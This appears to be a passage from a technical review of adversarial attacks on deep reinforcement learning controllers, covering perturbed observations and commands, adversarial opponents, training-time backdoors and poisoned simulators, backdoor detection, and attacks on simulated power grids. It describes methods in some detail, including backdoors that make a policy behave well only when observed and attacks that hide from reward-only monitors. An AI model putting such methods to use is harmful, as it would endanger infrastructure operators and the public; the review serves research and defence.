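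An attacker can decide when to alter a policy's input by measuring the gap between the probabilities of its most and least favoured actions. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. When the gap passes a threshold, the attacker alters the frame by less than 0.007 per pixel to bring about the least favoured action. Across five Atari games, altering about 25 per cent of frames in this way did as much damage as altering all of them. That is still a lot of frames for an intruder who hopes to stay hidden, but the result means that a policy's confidence does not protect it, because the attacker uses that confidence to time the attack.

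A saboteur would probably rather steer a machine to a particular state than lower its score. Lin and colleagues also tested an attack of this kind. The attacker first trains a model on recorded video to predict how the game will look after a series of actions. At each step, it samples 2,000 possible series, keeps the 400 that end nearest to the target state, and refines them. It then alters the current frame so that the policy takes the first action of the best series, waits for the game to respond, and plans again. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded in more than 70 per cent of tries in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the video predictions less accurate.

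Lin and colleagues generated the target states by running random sequences of actions in the game, and did not choose them for being dangerous. A state that wrecks a machine may be much harder to reach, because designers and training both tend to keep the machine away from it. The attacker would also need a good model of the machine. The attack's failures in Seaquest and Chopper Command suggest that unpredictable surroundings give some protection against it.

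### Changed commands

An attacker who controls the link between the controller and the motors can alter the commands without changing the observations. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of distributing a fixed amount of change to the commands. The main test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small craft has to land using engines for vertical and sideways movement. The attacker knew the policy's weights and could run a copy of the simulator.

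One version of the attack spread the budget evenly and, at each step, made the change that looked most harmful at that moment. The other simulated several steps ahead and saved the budget for the steps where it would do the most harm. With a budget of 3 units over five steps, only the planned attack lowered the score. With 5 units, both attacks lowered it, and the planned attack lowered it severely. An engineer who tested only the first attack would have thought a budget of 3 was harmless. The advantage of planning shrank at higher budgets, where either attack was enough to ruin the landing.

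An attacker can also work without access to the policy's weights. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a working copy of a policy that drives a simulated robot to a goal. The attacker added its own adjustment to each command and earned reward as the robot approached a different goal, with no penalty for large adjustments.

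Under attack, a simple point-like robot reached the attacker's goal an average of 11.1 times per 1,000-step run, and its own goal 0.8 times. A car with more complicated dynamics reached the attacker's goal 5.5 times and its own 4.7 times. Results varied widely among the five attackers that Lee and colleagues trained for each robot. Four did well against the point robot, but only two made real progress against the car.

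Those attackers received only the robot's commands and the distance to their own goal. Others that also received the robot's sensor readings did worse, and brought the point robot to their goal only 6.2 times per run. Lee and colleagues suspect that the commands already contained enough information and that the extra readings acted as noise in training. If so, an intruder who has tapped the actuators doesn't need to tap the sensors too.

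Steering a robot by altering its commands is harder in one respect than steering it by altering its observations. The policy still receives true readings, so at the next step it tries to correct what the attacker did, through the same feedback that keeps ordinary control loops stable. Car policies that often sent the strongest possible command in either direction resisted the attackers best. But this on-off control wears out machinery, as Lee and colleagues note, and in theory policies resist observation attacks better when their commands change little as the readings change.

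The two experiments that altered commands show little about the weaknesses of deep networks, because neither included a PID controller for comparison. An attacker who can rewrite the signals to a motor could also disrupt a robot run by a PID controller, so the danger here comes mostly from access to the equipment.

### An opponent that wins lying down

Sometimes an attacker can't directly change a policy's inputs or commands. A pedestrian, for example, can affect what a driverless car's camera records by walking around, but can't adjust individual pixels. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether such indirect influence is enough to defeat a trained policy.

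The experiments used contests between two simulated robots. The victims were existing policies that had each trained against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The attacker controlled the opposing robot and did not know the victim's weights, which stayed fixed while the attacker trained. That training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's.

In one contest, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and cross a finish line. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the attacker's blocker won 86 per cent. The attacker's blocker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

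Blockers that moved randomly or applied no force each won less than 1 per cent of games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to confuse the runner. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This "blind" runner beat the attacker's blocker in 99 per cent of games, although it lost to the normal blocker more often than before. The attacker's blocker's posture therefore had the same effect as a false observation, even though every reading was true. A second sensor would not have helped, because it would have given the same true reading.

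The attack does not always work. In a sumo contest, where a fallen robot loses at once, the attacker's robot learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against two other victims the attacker won less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also performed poorly with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer values through which to influence the victim (15 joint positions, compared with 24 for the humanoid), which is consistent with research on classifiers. But four-legged robots are also harder to tip over, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

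Like Zhang and colleagues' learned attackers, this one needs a lot of practice against the victim. Extra training against the strange blocker protected the runner from it, but the same method then produced a new blocker that defeated the runner.

### Attacks that raise the reward

Most of these attackers try to lower the victim's reward. An attacker who wants to cause damage can need a different aim if the victim has learned to respect safety limits. Liu and colleagues tried a standard attack, which changes the policy's action as much as possible, on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. It reduced the reward but did not reliably cause safety violations, and in one task it caused fewer than random noise did. They think the loss of reward may itself keep the robot away from dangerous places. For example, a car that barely moves earns little reward but stays within the speed limit.

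Their alternative relies on the fact that any policy earning more reward than the best policy within the safety limit must break that limit. Otherwise, it would itself be the best policy within the limit. An attacker who pushes the reward above that level will therefore cause violations without aiming at them.

The attacker needs the policy's weights and a second network that estimates the future reward from each action. At every step, the attacker searches the permitted range of false readings for the one that makes the policy choose the action with the highest estimated reward. In the table, the penalty is the number of safety limit violations, and each figure is an average over 250 runs.

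| Task | Largest change per reading | Reward, no attack | Reward, attacked | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.05 | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, running | 0.025 | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 0.025 | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circling | 0.05 | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circling | 0.025 | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
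| Four-legged robot, circling | 0.025 | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

In four of the six tasks, including the running car described earlier, the reward rose while violations multiplied, so a monitor that tracked only reward would have missed the attack. In the other two, the reward fell, by a third for the circling car and by more than four-fifths for the circling drone, and the same monitor would probably have caught both. The attack is therefore less reliably stealthy than the theory suggests, because the theory assumes an optimal policy and a large enough range of false readings. A trained policy may not be optimal, and a small range may not be enough.

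The attack increased violations in every task, and in three tasks it caused clearly more violations than a rival attack that aimed at them directly. A monitor that measured speed or position independently would detect the violations, as long as the attacker couldn't falsify its readings too.

### How the early results have held up

The sensitivity that Huang and colleagues found in Atari games has turned up nearly everywhere researchers have looked, including in tasks with continuous commands such as motor torques. Their finding that attacks transfer between policies has held up less well, at least with the method they used, the fast gradient sign method. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attacks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and mechanisms. The fast gradient sign method became much less effective when the attacker had to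 work from a substitute policy, particularly on a humanoid, a pendulum and a walking robot. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the altered inputs suited the substitute too closely. The paper's own attack did better both with and without the target's weights. Results varied more from run to run without the weights.

Attacks on simulated robot arms had some of the largest effects. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five kinds of policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Attacks that used knowledge of the policy's weights reduced average task success by at least 65 per cent for every task and algorithm. Attacks transferred from other policies reduced it by up to 88, 99 and 100 per cent on three tasks. None of these policies had learned from rewards, which supports the view that the weakness comes from the deep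 network and the control loop rather than from reinforcement learning.

Attackers now also need less access to safety-trained policies. Liu and colleagues' attacker had the victim's weights, while *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes an attacker with 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task. This attacker trained its own policy in the simulator and learned to treat situations that appeared in that policy's runs but not in the recordings as probably forbidden. It also learned from the recordings how the robot responds to commands. It used both models to search for false readings that would lead its own policy into forbidden situations, then fed the same readings to the target.

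The attack caused more violations than any other attack with equally little access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. This was an easy comparison to win, since the other attacks included random changes to the readings. In 7 of those 12 combinations, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost, which is more impressive. Operators who publish recordings of a robot behaving well, perhaps to help others train safe controllers, may therefore also be helping attackers. But the attackers would still need an accurate simulator, which even the cooling plants' engineers lacked.

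Several other lines of work are too new to support firm conclusions. *SEBA* (2025) attacks policies that control simulated robots from camera images, without access to the policies' weights, and describes itself as the first study to do so. *ARB4WM* (2026) is a benchmark for controllers built around a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. It is meant to identify which part of such a controller fails under attack, which earlier experiments did not establish.

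Tests of trained policies have become more demanding, and surviving only the fast gradient sign method used in 2017 is now weak evidence of robustness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the history of attacks from that method to attackers trained by reinforcement learning, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, and then to attacks that exploit the connection between successive time steps. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, test their policies against a large and varied population of attackers that adapt to the victim.

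Andam and colleagues also found that the constant α in the bound that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 is wrong. They replaced it with 2 max|*R*|/(1 − γ)², in a version of the bound that averages over the states the policy visits. If no reward is larger than 1, the constant rises from 182 to 200 at γ = 0.9, and the bound remains loose.

### From a lower score to a broken machine

The observation attacks give the attacker control that few intruders would have. In the experiments with safety-trained robots, the attacker can change every reading at every step, and only the size of each change is limited. Someone with that much control could often do harm more simply, such as by holding one reading at a false value until the equipment overheats. Small changes matter most where alarms or human operators would catch the cruder attack.

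The size limit is hard to translate to real systems. In the work with recorded demonstrations, the researchers applied it to the raw readings and chose it separately for each task, going up to 0.2 for some robots and no higher than 0.007 for a simulated car on a road. The same limit may cover positions, speeds and angles, although a change of 0.05 can be trivial for one and obvious for another. The limit also doesn't require the false readings to agree with each other. A false position can contradict the false speed, and software that checks readings against a physical model of the plant might detect the mismatch. Lee and colleagues' attack on Lunar Lander likewise assumes a target with no active defences.

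Huang, Lin and Liu and their respective colleagues attacked only neural policies. They showed that these policies are fragile, but not how much more fragile they are than a well-tuned PID controller with the same sensors and the same attacker. That comparison would be useful for systems with a few dozen sensor readings, such as a cooling plant. It hardly applies when the input is a camera image, since a PID controller can't use one.

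Most of the experiments also measure harm as lost reward, which is a poor guide to physical damage. In one run of Lunar Lander, the attacked craft touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out. It lost points for using fuel, but nothing broke. Counting safety violations is better but can also mislead. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* points out that the total for a run depends on how long the run lasts. An attack that ends the run early may therefore lower the total while doing more damage.

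## Attacks during training: poisoned rewards, data and simulators

An attacker who corrupts a policy's training can stop interfering once the fault is in the policy's weights, whereas misleading a finished policy usually requires interference for as long as the damage is to continue.

Poisoning a classifier usually means adding bad examples to its training set, as when a spammer labels spam as harmless mail. The training set comes from a fixed source, so tampering changes its statistics, and Behzadan and Munir note that most defences look for such a change. But a reinforcement learner collects its own data, which change whenever the policy improves or the learner tries something new. Suppose a cooling controller learns in March that running two chillers at low load uses less energy than running one at high load. Its April data will look very different from its February data, although nobody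 has tampered with them. Operators would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every such change.

A defender can still check whether each record is possible, even while exploration keeps shifting the mix of records. Exploration can't push a reward outside its natural range, for example, or make a pump move water while it is switched off.

### A corrupted reward

Behzadan and Munir describe reward tampering with a corruption function *C*, which can act differently in each state. If the true reward in state *s* is *Ṙ*(*s*), the learner receives

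$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\bigl(\dot{R}(s)\bigr)$$

and looks for the policy that earns the most of the false reward *R̂*. The learning algorithm may work perfectly, but it solves the wrong problem.

Their example is a driverless vehicle that earns reward according to its GPS-measured distance from a destination, while an attacker spoofs the GPS signal. In an illustration with invented numbers, the left road at a junction leads to the depot and the right road leads directly away from it. The vehicle travels 20 metres per step, and its reward is the number of metres by which the measured distance to the depot has fallen. Ten steps on the left road earn 200, and ten on the right road earn −200. An attacker near the right road then broadcasts signals that make the vehicle appear to get 30 metres closer at every step. The function *C* changes nothing on the left road but turns −20 into +30 on the right,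 where ten steps now seem to earn 300, so the vehicle learns to turn right.

If the vehicle recognises the junction by camera and has stopped learning, it will keep turning right even after the spoofing stops and its GPS works again. If it is still learning, it will receive the true reward of −200 each time it takes the right-hand road, and will eventually correct itself.

A constant error can do less lasting harm. Suppose every GPS position along a straight road is 200 metres off during training, and the policy also steers by GPS. The vehicle learns to drive until the measured distance is zero, which is the right rule once the readings are correct.

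### How a backdoor gets in

The misled vehicle takes the wrong road on every trip, so an ordinary test drive would expose the fault. A backdoor avoids this by causing the bad behaviour only when a trigger is present. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was the first to demonstrate a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning, in policies being trained to play six Atari games.

The attacker picks a trigger that normal play never produces, here a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen, and a target action, such as "move right". At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps the patch on the current frame and sets the reward to +1 if the learner takes the target action and −1 otherwise. The attacker leaves all other frames and rewards unchanged. The policy that earns the most reward therefore takes the target action whenever the patch appears and otherwise plays well.

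Stamping a patch on 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025 per cent, was enough to implant a backdoor. When the patch was visible, the policies took the attacker's target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time. In Breakout, where missing the ball loses a life, one backdoored policy lasted an average of 24 frames per life with the patch, while a normal policy lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored policy lasted 660 frames and the normal one 613, so a buyer who tested the backdoored policy in ordinary play would not have noticed the backdoor.

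The tiny percentage is a little misleading because simulators generate millions of records. The cooling plants described earlier produced about 300 a day, so 20,000 records would be more than two months of their output. A poisoning rate measured in a simulator therefore doesn't carry over directly to equipment that learns from its own slow operation.

Rewards of +1 and −1 are also too small for some tasks. Suppose that a good action earns 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the run with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the good action is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9, and a bonus of 1 is too small to outweigh that. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) solved this problem by waiting until a run had finished, then subtracting from each poisoned step's reward an estimate of the reward that followed it. In the example, the good action's altered reward is −9, which cancels its future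 value, while the target action gets 1. The attack also adjusts the reward for the step before, so that the tampering doesn't affect normal behaviour.

The SleeperNets attack achieved a 100 per cent success rate in six tasks, including simulated driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. The poisoned policies kept at least 96.5 per cent of their normal performance on average. In the trading task, the attack altered only 0.0006 per cent of the training steps. However, it required an intruder on the training machine who could read and change observations and rewards.

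### Rewriting stored experience

A simple range check can detect both attacks. In *Q\*bert*, another Atari game, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) found that the attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Flagging any reward outside the normal range would catch these without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can erase the tampering.

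They then designed an attack, Q-Incept, that keeps every reward within the normal range and falsifies the record of what the learner did. The attacker trains a separate network to estimate how good each action is, and uses it to find moments in the stored experience when the learner's action worked out well. At those moments, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. Training on this record teaches the learner that the target action had a good result, although the learner never took that action.

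Suppose the controller in a cooling plant opens a valve and energy use falls. An intruder could change the training record to show that the controller closed the valve, while leaving the energy figure and later temperatures unaltered. A separate log of commands, on a machine the intruder hadn't reached, would reveal the change.

The table compares the three attacks when each had to keep rewards within the range seen so far. Success is the average probability that the policy takes the target action when the trigger is present.

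| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Q\*bert* | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging on a motorway | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Driving a robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

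Merging was the hardest task to poison, even with one step in ten altered. Rathbun and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that a crash ends the run at once, so the target action loses the agent a lot of reward. Another is that the task has no negative rewards that the attacker could use as penalties. Designers may therefore be able to set up a task so that it is harder to poison. In normal driving, the policy poisoned with Q-Incept scored only about 2 per cent less than policies on which the other two attacks had failed.

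Breakout was the easiest to poison, probably because the player can often stand still for several frames without consequence. By the same reasoning, a slow process such as cooling, where one poor setpoint rarely matters much, might be easier to poison than a car.

### A doctored simulator

The supplier of a simulator has much less access than an intruder on the training machine, who can do almost anything. Many simulators only receive actions and return states, while the developer's own code computes the reward. Daze, a simulator attack that Rathbun and colleagues published in 2026, works within these limits.

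At a small, random share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and lets the learner choose again, so the target action carries no penalty. If the learner does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for several steps. A robot that moves at random usually does badly, so the reward falls even though the developer's code computes it correctly. The learner therefore learns to take the target action whenever the trigger appears.

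Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal in the doctored simulator always takes the target action when triggered, and is also optimal in the unmodified simulator. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best policy, which is true of most tasks a controller would be trained for. A better learning algorithm should therefore learn both the task and the backdoor more reliably, so it offers no protection against the attack.

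In three standard tasks with simulated bodies, triggers at 1 per cent of steps gave attack success rates of 92 to 98.5 per cent. Normal performance was about the same as without poisoning. In one task, the simulator had to override the learner's commands in only 0.3 per cent of steps.

The trigger in those tasks was an extra input that no real sensor would produce, so the figures measure how well training can plant a backdoor, but not how easily an attacker could activate it. Two further tasks used triggers that a robot's depth camera could detect. In simulation, these attacks had success rates of 92 and 93 per cent and reduced normal performance by 5 and 11 per cent. The tests on physical robots were demonstrations and did not measure a success rate.

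A developer could easily overlook the tampering. Many developers use domain randomisation, varying the simulator at random during training so that the policy copes with the real world. Strange images and commands that don't take effect look like part of the randomisation. Testing the simulator with randomisation switched off might help, but an attacker could write the attack to switch off at the same time. Rathbun and colleagues advise developers to use simulators whose code they can inspect, although an inspection may still miss the attack.

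### Finding a planted trigger

A company that buys a finished model may have only the file, without the training data or the simulator. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-year programme run by a US intelligence research agency to detect backdoors in such files. One threat it covers is an attacker who downloads a public model, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it under a similar name.

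Some of the programme's triggers could occur without tampering with sensors. In one task, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava, and the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross. In another, a simulated car had to reach a target, and the trigger was a pattern of movement by other objects, such as flanking or tailing the car. When this pattern occurred, the backdoored car headed for an obstacle.

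Teams of researchers competed to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The report scores them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.989 for a version of the lava task and 0.947 for a task that required memory.

These results are encouraging, but the averages include only detectors that had already met a performance threshold. The teams also had sample models from the same task, although in some later rounds they had only one clean and one backdoored model. The buyer of a controller for a particular plant may have no such samples. A competent attacker would also aim for high normal performance, and in the memory task detectors were right only about 85 per cent of the time on models with higher normal rewards, compared with about 95 per cent on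 those with lower ones.

When backdoors are rare, even a good detector flags mostly clean files. Suppose one file in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors but also flags 10 per cent of clean files. Among 1,000 files, it will flag about 101, of which 100 are clean. Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so it is safer to discard a suspect model and train a new one with trusted tools.

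Reese and colleagues also tested whether policies would learn on their own to behave well only when observed. None did, but the team could easily plant this behaviour by poisoning. A policy with such a backdoor could pass every supervised acceptance test.

Methods that find backdoors in classifiers work poorly on reinforcement learning policies. Kiourti and colleagues tried one that reconstructs the trigger by searching for a small change that forces the model to give a particular output. It found something close to the real patch when the attack had a single target action, but failed when the backdoor made the policy act at random, because there was no single output to search for. A second method groups a network's internal responses and looks for an odd cluster, but there were too few poisoned frames to form one. Both methods also assume a fixed list of outputs, but a controller that can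 set a valve to any position between open and closed has no such list.

Another approach is to clean the observations before they reach the policy. One such defence learns from clean data what normal observations look like and removes whatever doesn't fit. In *Q\*bert* it cut Q-Incept's success rate to 18 per cent while the policy still played well. Rathbun and colleagues then ran the same cleaning process on their trigger and trained the policy to respond to what was left. After that, at every setting of the defence, either the attack succeeded or normal play collapsed. The defence also needs clean data, which a developer with a doctored simulator may not have.

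More recent methods look for the bad behaviour instead of the trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) points out that several older defences depend on unusual rewards and extensive retraining, and proposes monitoring a running policy for drift in its behaviour. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with triggers made up of a series of moves by another agent. It searches for moves that make the policy perform badly, then plans the policy's actions to avoid the trigger, without retraining.

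*TMT* (2026) reports a test of a detector on a real robot arm. The detector learned from normal runs of two pick-and-place tasks and was tested on two others, where it caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms. The arm's policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. RND, an older method for spotting unfamiliar data, did equally well, which suggests that the triggered behaviour was easy to recognise. This kind of detector raises the alarm only after the trigger has appeared, so the equipment needs a safe fallback that can take over in time.

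### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

If a company trains an industrial controller in a simulator and then stops updating it, a false meter reading in the plant can still cause a bad decision, but it can't change what the controller has learned. To poison the controller, an attacker has to act earlier, by altering the simulator, breaking into the training machine or tampering with the trained controller's file. The simulator and the file seem more plausible routes when they come from outside the company, because the attacker only has to supply something that the developer chooses to download.

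The attacker then has to make the trigger appear in the inputs of a controller inside a plant. If the controller reads 50 sensors, the trigger might be an unusual combination of readings. Someone who can falsify those readings could often mislead an ordinary controller directly, so a backdoor helps the attacker most when a small change to a few sensors' readings activates it. A trigger that can occur naturally, such as a rare combination of outdoor temperature and cooling demand, is more worrying. The attacker would then need no access to the plant, but would have little control over when the damage happened.

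An attacker can poison a controller that keeps learning in service by manipulating the plant itself. Suppose someone opens the loading doors of a cooled building whenever chiller 2 starts. The controller would learn that energy use rises when it starts chiller 2. The readings are true, the reward is correct and every record is physically possible, so the checks on individual records wouldn't catch the attack. This is similar to Daze, in which bad results follow every action the attacker doesn't want. The attack would take patience and repeated access to the building. TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze all poisoned training that took place in simulation, so they don't show how well this attack would work.

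Kiourti and colleagues warned in 2019 that systems that learn continuously need better protection before anyone uses them in critical applications where attackers can reach the learning process. Retraining can also prolong an attack's effects. The cooling controller was retrained daily on all its past data, so a false record from January would still affect training in June. Restoring an earlier model wouldn't solve the problem if the next round of training used the same records.

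Continued learning can sometimes repair the damage, as when the vehicle keeps receiving true rewards after the GPS spoofing ends. It is less likely to remove a backdoor, because if the trigger never appears in the new data, the controller gets no feedback that its response to the trigger is wrong.

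## Attacks in simulated power grids, buildings and traffic

Infrastructure simulators can show physical effects of an attack that a game score can't, such as voltages outside their limits, overloaded power lines and cars held at red lights. Some of these simulators can also run with a conventional controller or no controller, which helps to show how much of the harm comes from the neural network. In these studies, the attacks began after the controllers had finished training, and most attackers falsified what the controllers observed.

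### Voltage control

In a local electricity grid, voltage falls along a line as customers draw power and rises where solar panels feed power in. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a deep neural network to keep voltages within 5 per cent of their nominal value in PowerGym, a simulator of such grids. Their test grid had 123 connection points, called buses, and 20 solar installations. Each hour, the controller read the voltages, battery charge and previous equipment settings, then set the solar inverters, batteries, capacitor banks and tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage in steps of 0.625 per cent. Its reward penalised voltage deviations, energy losses and frequent switching.

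The attacker knew the network's weights and could alter only the voltage readings, each by up to 0.1. Chung and Zhang tried the fast gradient sign method and a stronger version, projected gradient descent, which takes 20 small steps instead of one large one. Over 50 simulated days, the controller allowed 650 voltage violations with unaltered readings, 3,000 under the fast gradient sign method and 5,437 under projected gradient descent.

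The stronger attack shifted 44 per cent of the readings by the full amount, compared with 92 per cent for the weaker one, so the pattern of false readings mattered as well as their size. The reward again reflected the physical result poorly. It fell from −7.1 to −23.3 under the weaker attack but only to −20.0 under the stronger one, even though the stronger attack caused nearly twice as many violations.

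If the readings are fractions of the nominal voltage, as is usual in power engineering, a shift of 0.1 is as wide as the permitted band from 0.95 to 1.05. Suppose the true voltage is 1.02 and the false reading is 0.92. A controller that raises the tap 13 steps to bring the reading to 1.00 pushes the true voltage to 1.10, twice as far from nominal as the limit allows. An ordinary automatic tap changer that relied on the same reading would make the same mistake. Chung and Zhang tested neither a conventional controller nor random errors of the same size, so their figures don't show how much of the harm comes from the neural network.

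The defence tested was adversarial training, in which the controller practises on falsified readings as well as true ones. The first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated training days used only true readings, so the controller could learn the basic task. After that, training mixed in falsified readings about half the time. A controller trained against projected gradient descent, the stronger of the two attacks, had no violations under either. One trained against the fast gradient sign method had none under that attack but 257 under projected gradient descent.

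This is a large improvement, but from a rather weak starting point. The undefended controller broke the voltage limits even with true readings, and without an attack it earned less reward than either defended controller. Some of the gain may come from better training. The defended controllers may also have learned to rely on the previous equipment settings, which the attacker couldn't change. An attacker who could falsify those settings too, or who trained against the defended controller, would provide a harder test. The defence may also wear out tap changers faster, because the controller that trained against the stronger attack switched equipment about 40 per cent more often when it faced the weaker one.

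Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, had already compared learned and conventional controllers on a similar task. They used the simulator Gym-ANM to model grids with 6 and 39 buses, where the controller sets the power of generators and batteries. Two of the three controllers learned by deep reinforcement learning, one with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the other with A2C. The third used model-predictive control (MPC) with a simplified model of the grid.

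The attacker didn't know the learned controllers' weights but could query the controllers to estimate which changes to the readings would distort their actions most. The total size of the changes was at most 0.05 on a normalised scale. The table gives average rewards, which are negative because they add up penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits.

| Grid | Controller | True readings | Random noise | Chosen false readings |
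|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 39 buses | MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

On the small grid, the false readings hardly affected MPC, but both learned controllers, which had outperformed MPC without them, did much worse than it. On the larger grid, MPC's penalty rose by about 70 per cent, while the learned controllers' penalties rose more than fivefold. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a deep network can make a controller more fragile than a conventional one on the same grid.

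This is still only one comparison, and MPC started with a model of the grid, which the learned controllers didn't have. The results also varied widely between test cases. On the larger grid, the PPO controller did better with random noise than with true readings, which suggests it was poorly trained.

### From a false reading to an overloaded line

Chen and colleagues also tested an attack meant to overload one chosen power line. On the 6-bus grid, slightly false readings led the PPO controller to charge a battery during the hours of highest demand. One line was overloaded for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test.

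Suppose that the line can carry 20 megawatts and that the customers at its far end draw 18 in the evening. A battery beside them normally supplies 5, so the line carries 13. The attacker shifts the readings by a few per cent, in the combination to which the network is most sensitive, and the controller charges the battery at 5 megawatts instead of discharging it. The line now carries 23 megawatts, 15 per cent above its limit. Heating grows with the square of the current, so the wire gets about 32 per cent more heat than it can safely take. It stretches and sags, and may eventually touch a tree.

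In a real grid, a protective relay would probably disconnect the line before that. The wire would survive, but customers would lose power unless another line could supply them, and that line might then be overloaded too. Operators might also intervene earlier. If an attacker can change each meter reading by only 5 per cent, 23 megawatts can be made to look like about 21.9, which is still above the limit and would set off an alarm, so the overload is harder to hide than the altered readings that caused it.

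The 8-hour overload was also an atypical example. On average, the targeted line stayed below its limit under every controller, although it had two to three times as much spare capacity under MPC as under the learned controllers.

### Rerouting power through a grid

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation, so that power takes another route. Even a small grid has an enormous number of possible arrangements, which makes the task attractive for reinforcement learning. The competition series Learning to Run a Power Network uses the simulator Grid2Op, in which a controller must keep a grid running as demand changes every five minutes. In this simulator, an overload can spread from line to line and cause a blackout.

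Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked two winners of these competitions by disconnecting power lines, without falsifying any readings. The attacker could cut one line every 50 steps and could target only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss would immediately black out the grid, and used reinforcement learning to train the attacker to choose the most harmful cut. The table shows the average number of five-minute steps each controller survived, out of a maximum of 864 on the larger grid.

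| Competition winner | Grid | No cuts | Random cuts | Chosen cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 14 buses | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST | 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL | 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 7 |

The PARL controller had kept its grid running for three days, but chosen line cuts caused a blackout within about 35 minutes. Most successful attacks needed only one cut. But for the KAIST controller on the larger grid, random cuts did nearly as much damage as chosen ones, so its main weakness was that it coped poorly with any unexpected loss of a line. Utilities generally plan their grids to survive the loss of any single line.

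The results are better evidence about grids with a missing line than about neural networks. Pan and colleagues didn't test the same cuts on a conventional controller or a human operator. An attacker trained against the KAIST controller also succeeded against two others it hadn't trained against, reducing one from 451 steps to 98 and the other from 128 to 27. Pan and colleagues conclude that it had learned which lines are critical. Knowing this would help an attacker whatever controlled the grid.

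After further training against the attacker, the KAIST controller completed every test run without cuts and survived the same attacker for 333 steps (about 28 hours), up from 46 (about 4 hours). The grid still blacked out, and the test did not let the attacker adapt to the improved controller.

Unexpected outages were also hard to handle in later work. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes Grid2Op's standard opponent, which disconnects a random line from a fixed list, waits before its next attack and restores the line automatically.

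The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives results for 12 versions of a PPO controller on a 14-bus grid with an opponent present. A full run lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days. None of the 12 versions completed a run, and each survived only about 5 per cent of the steps.

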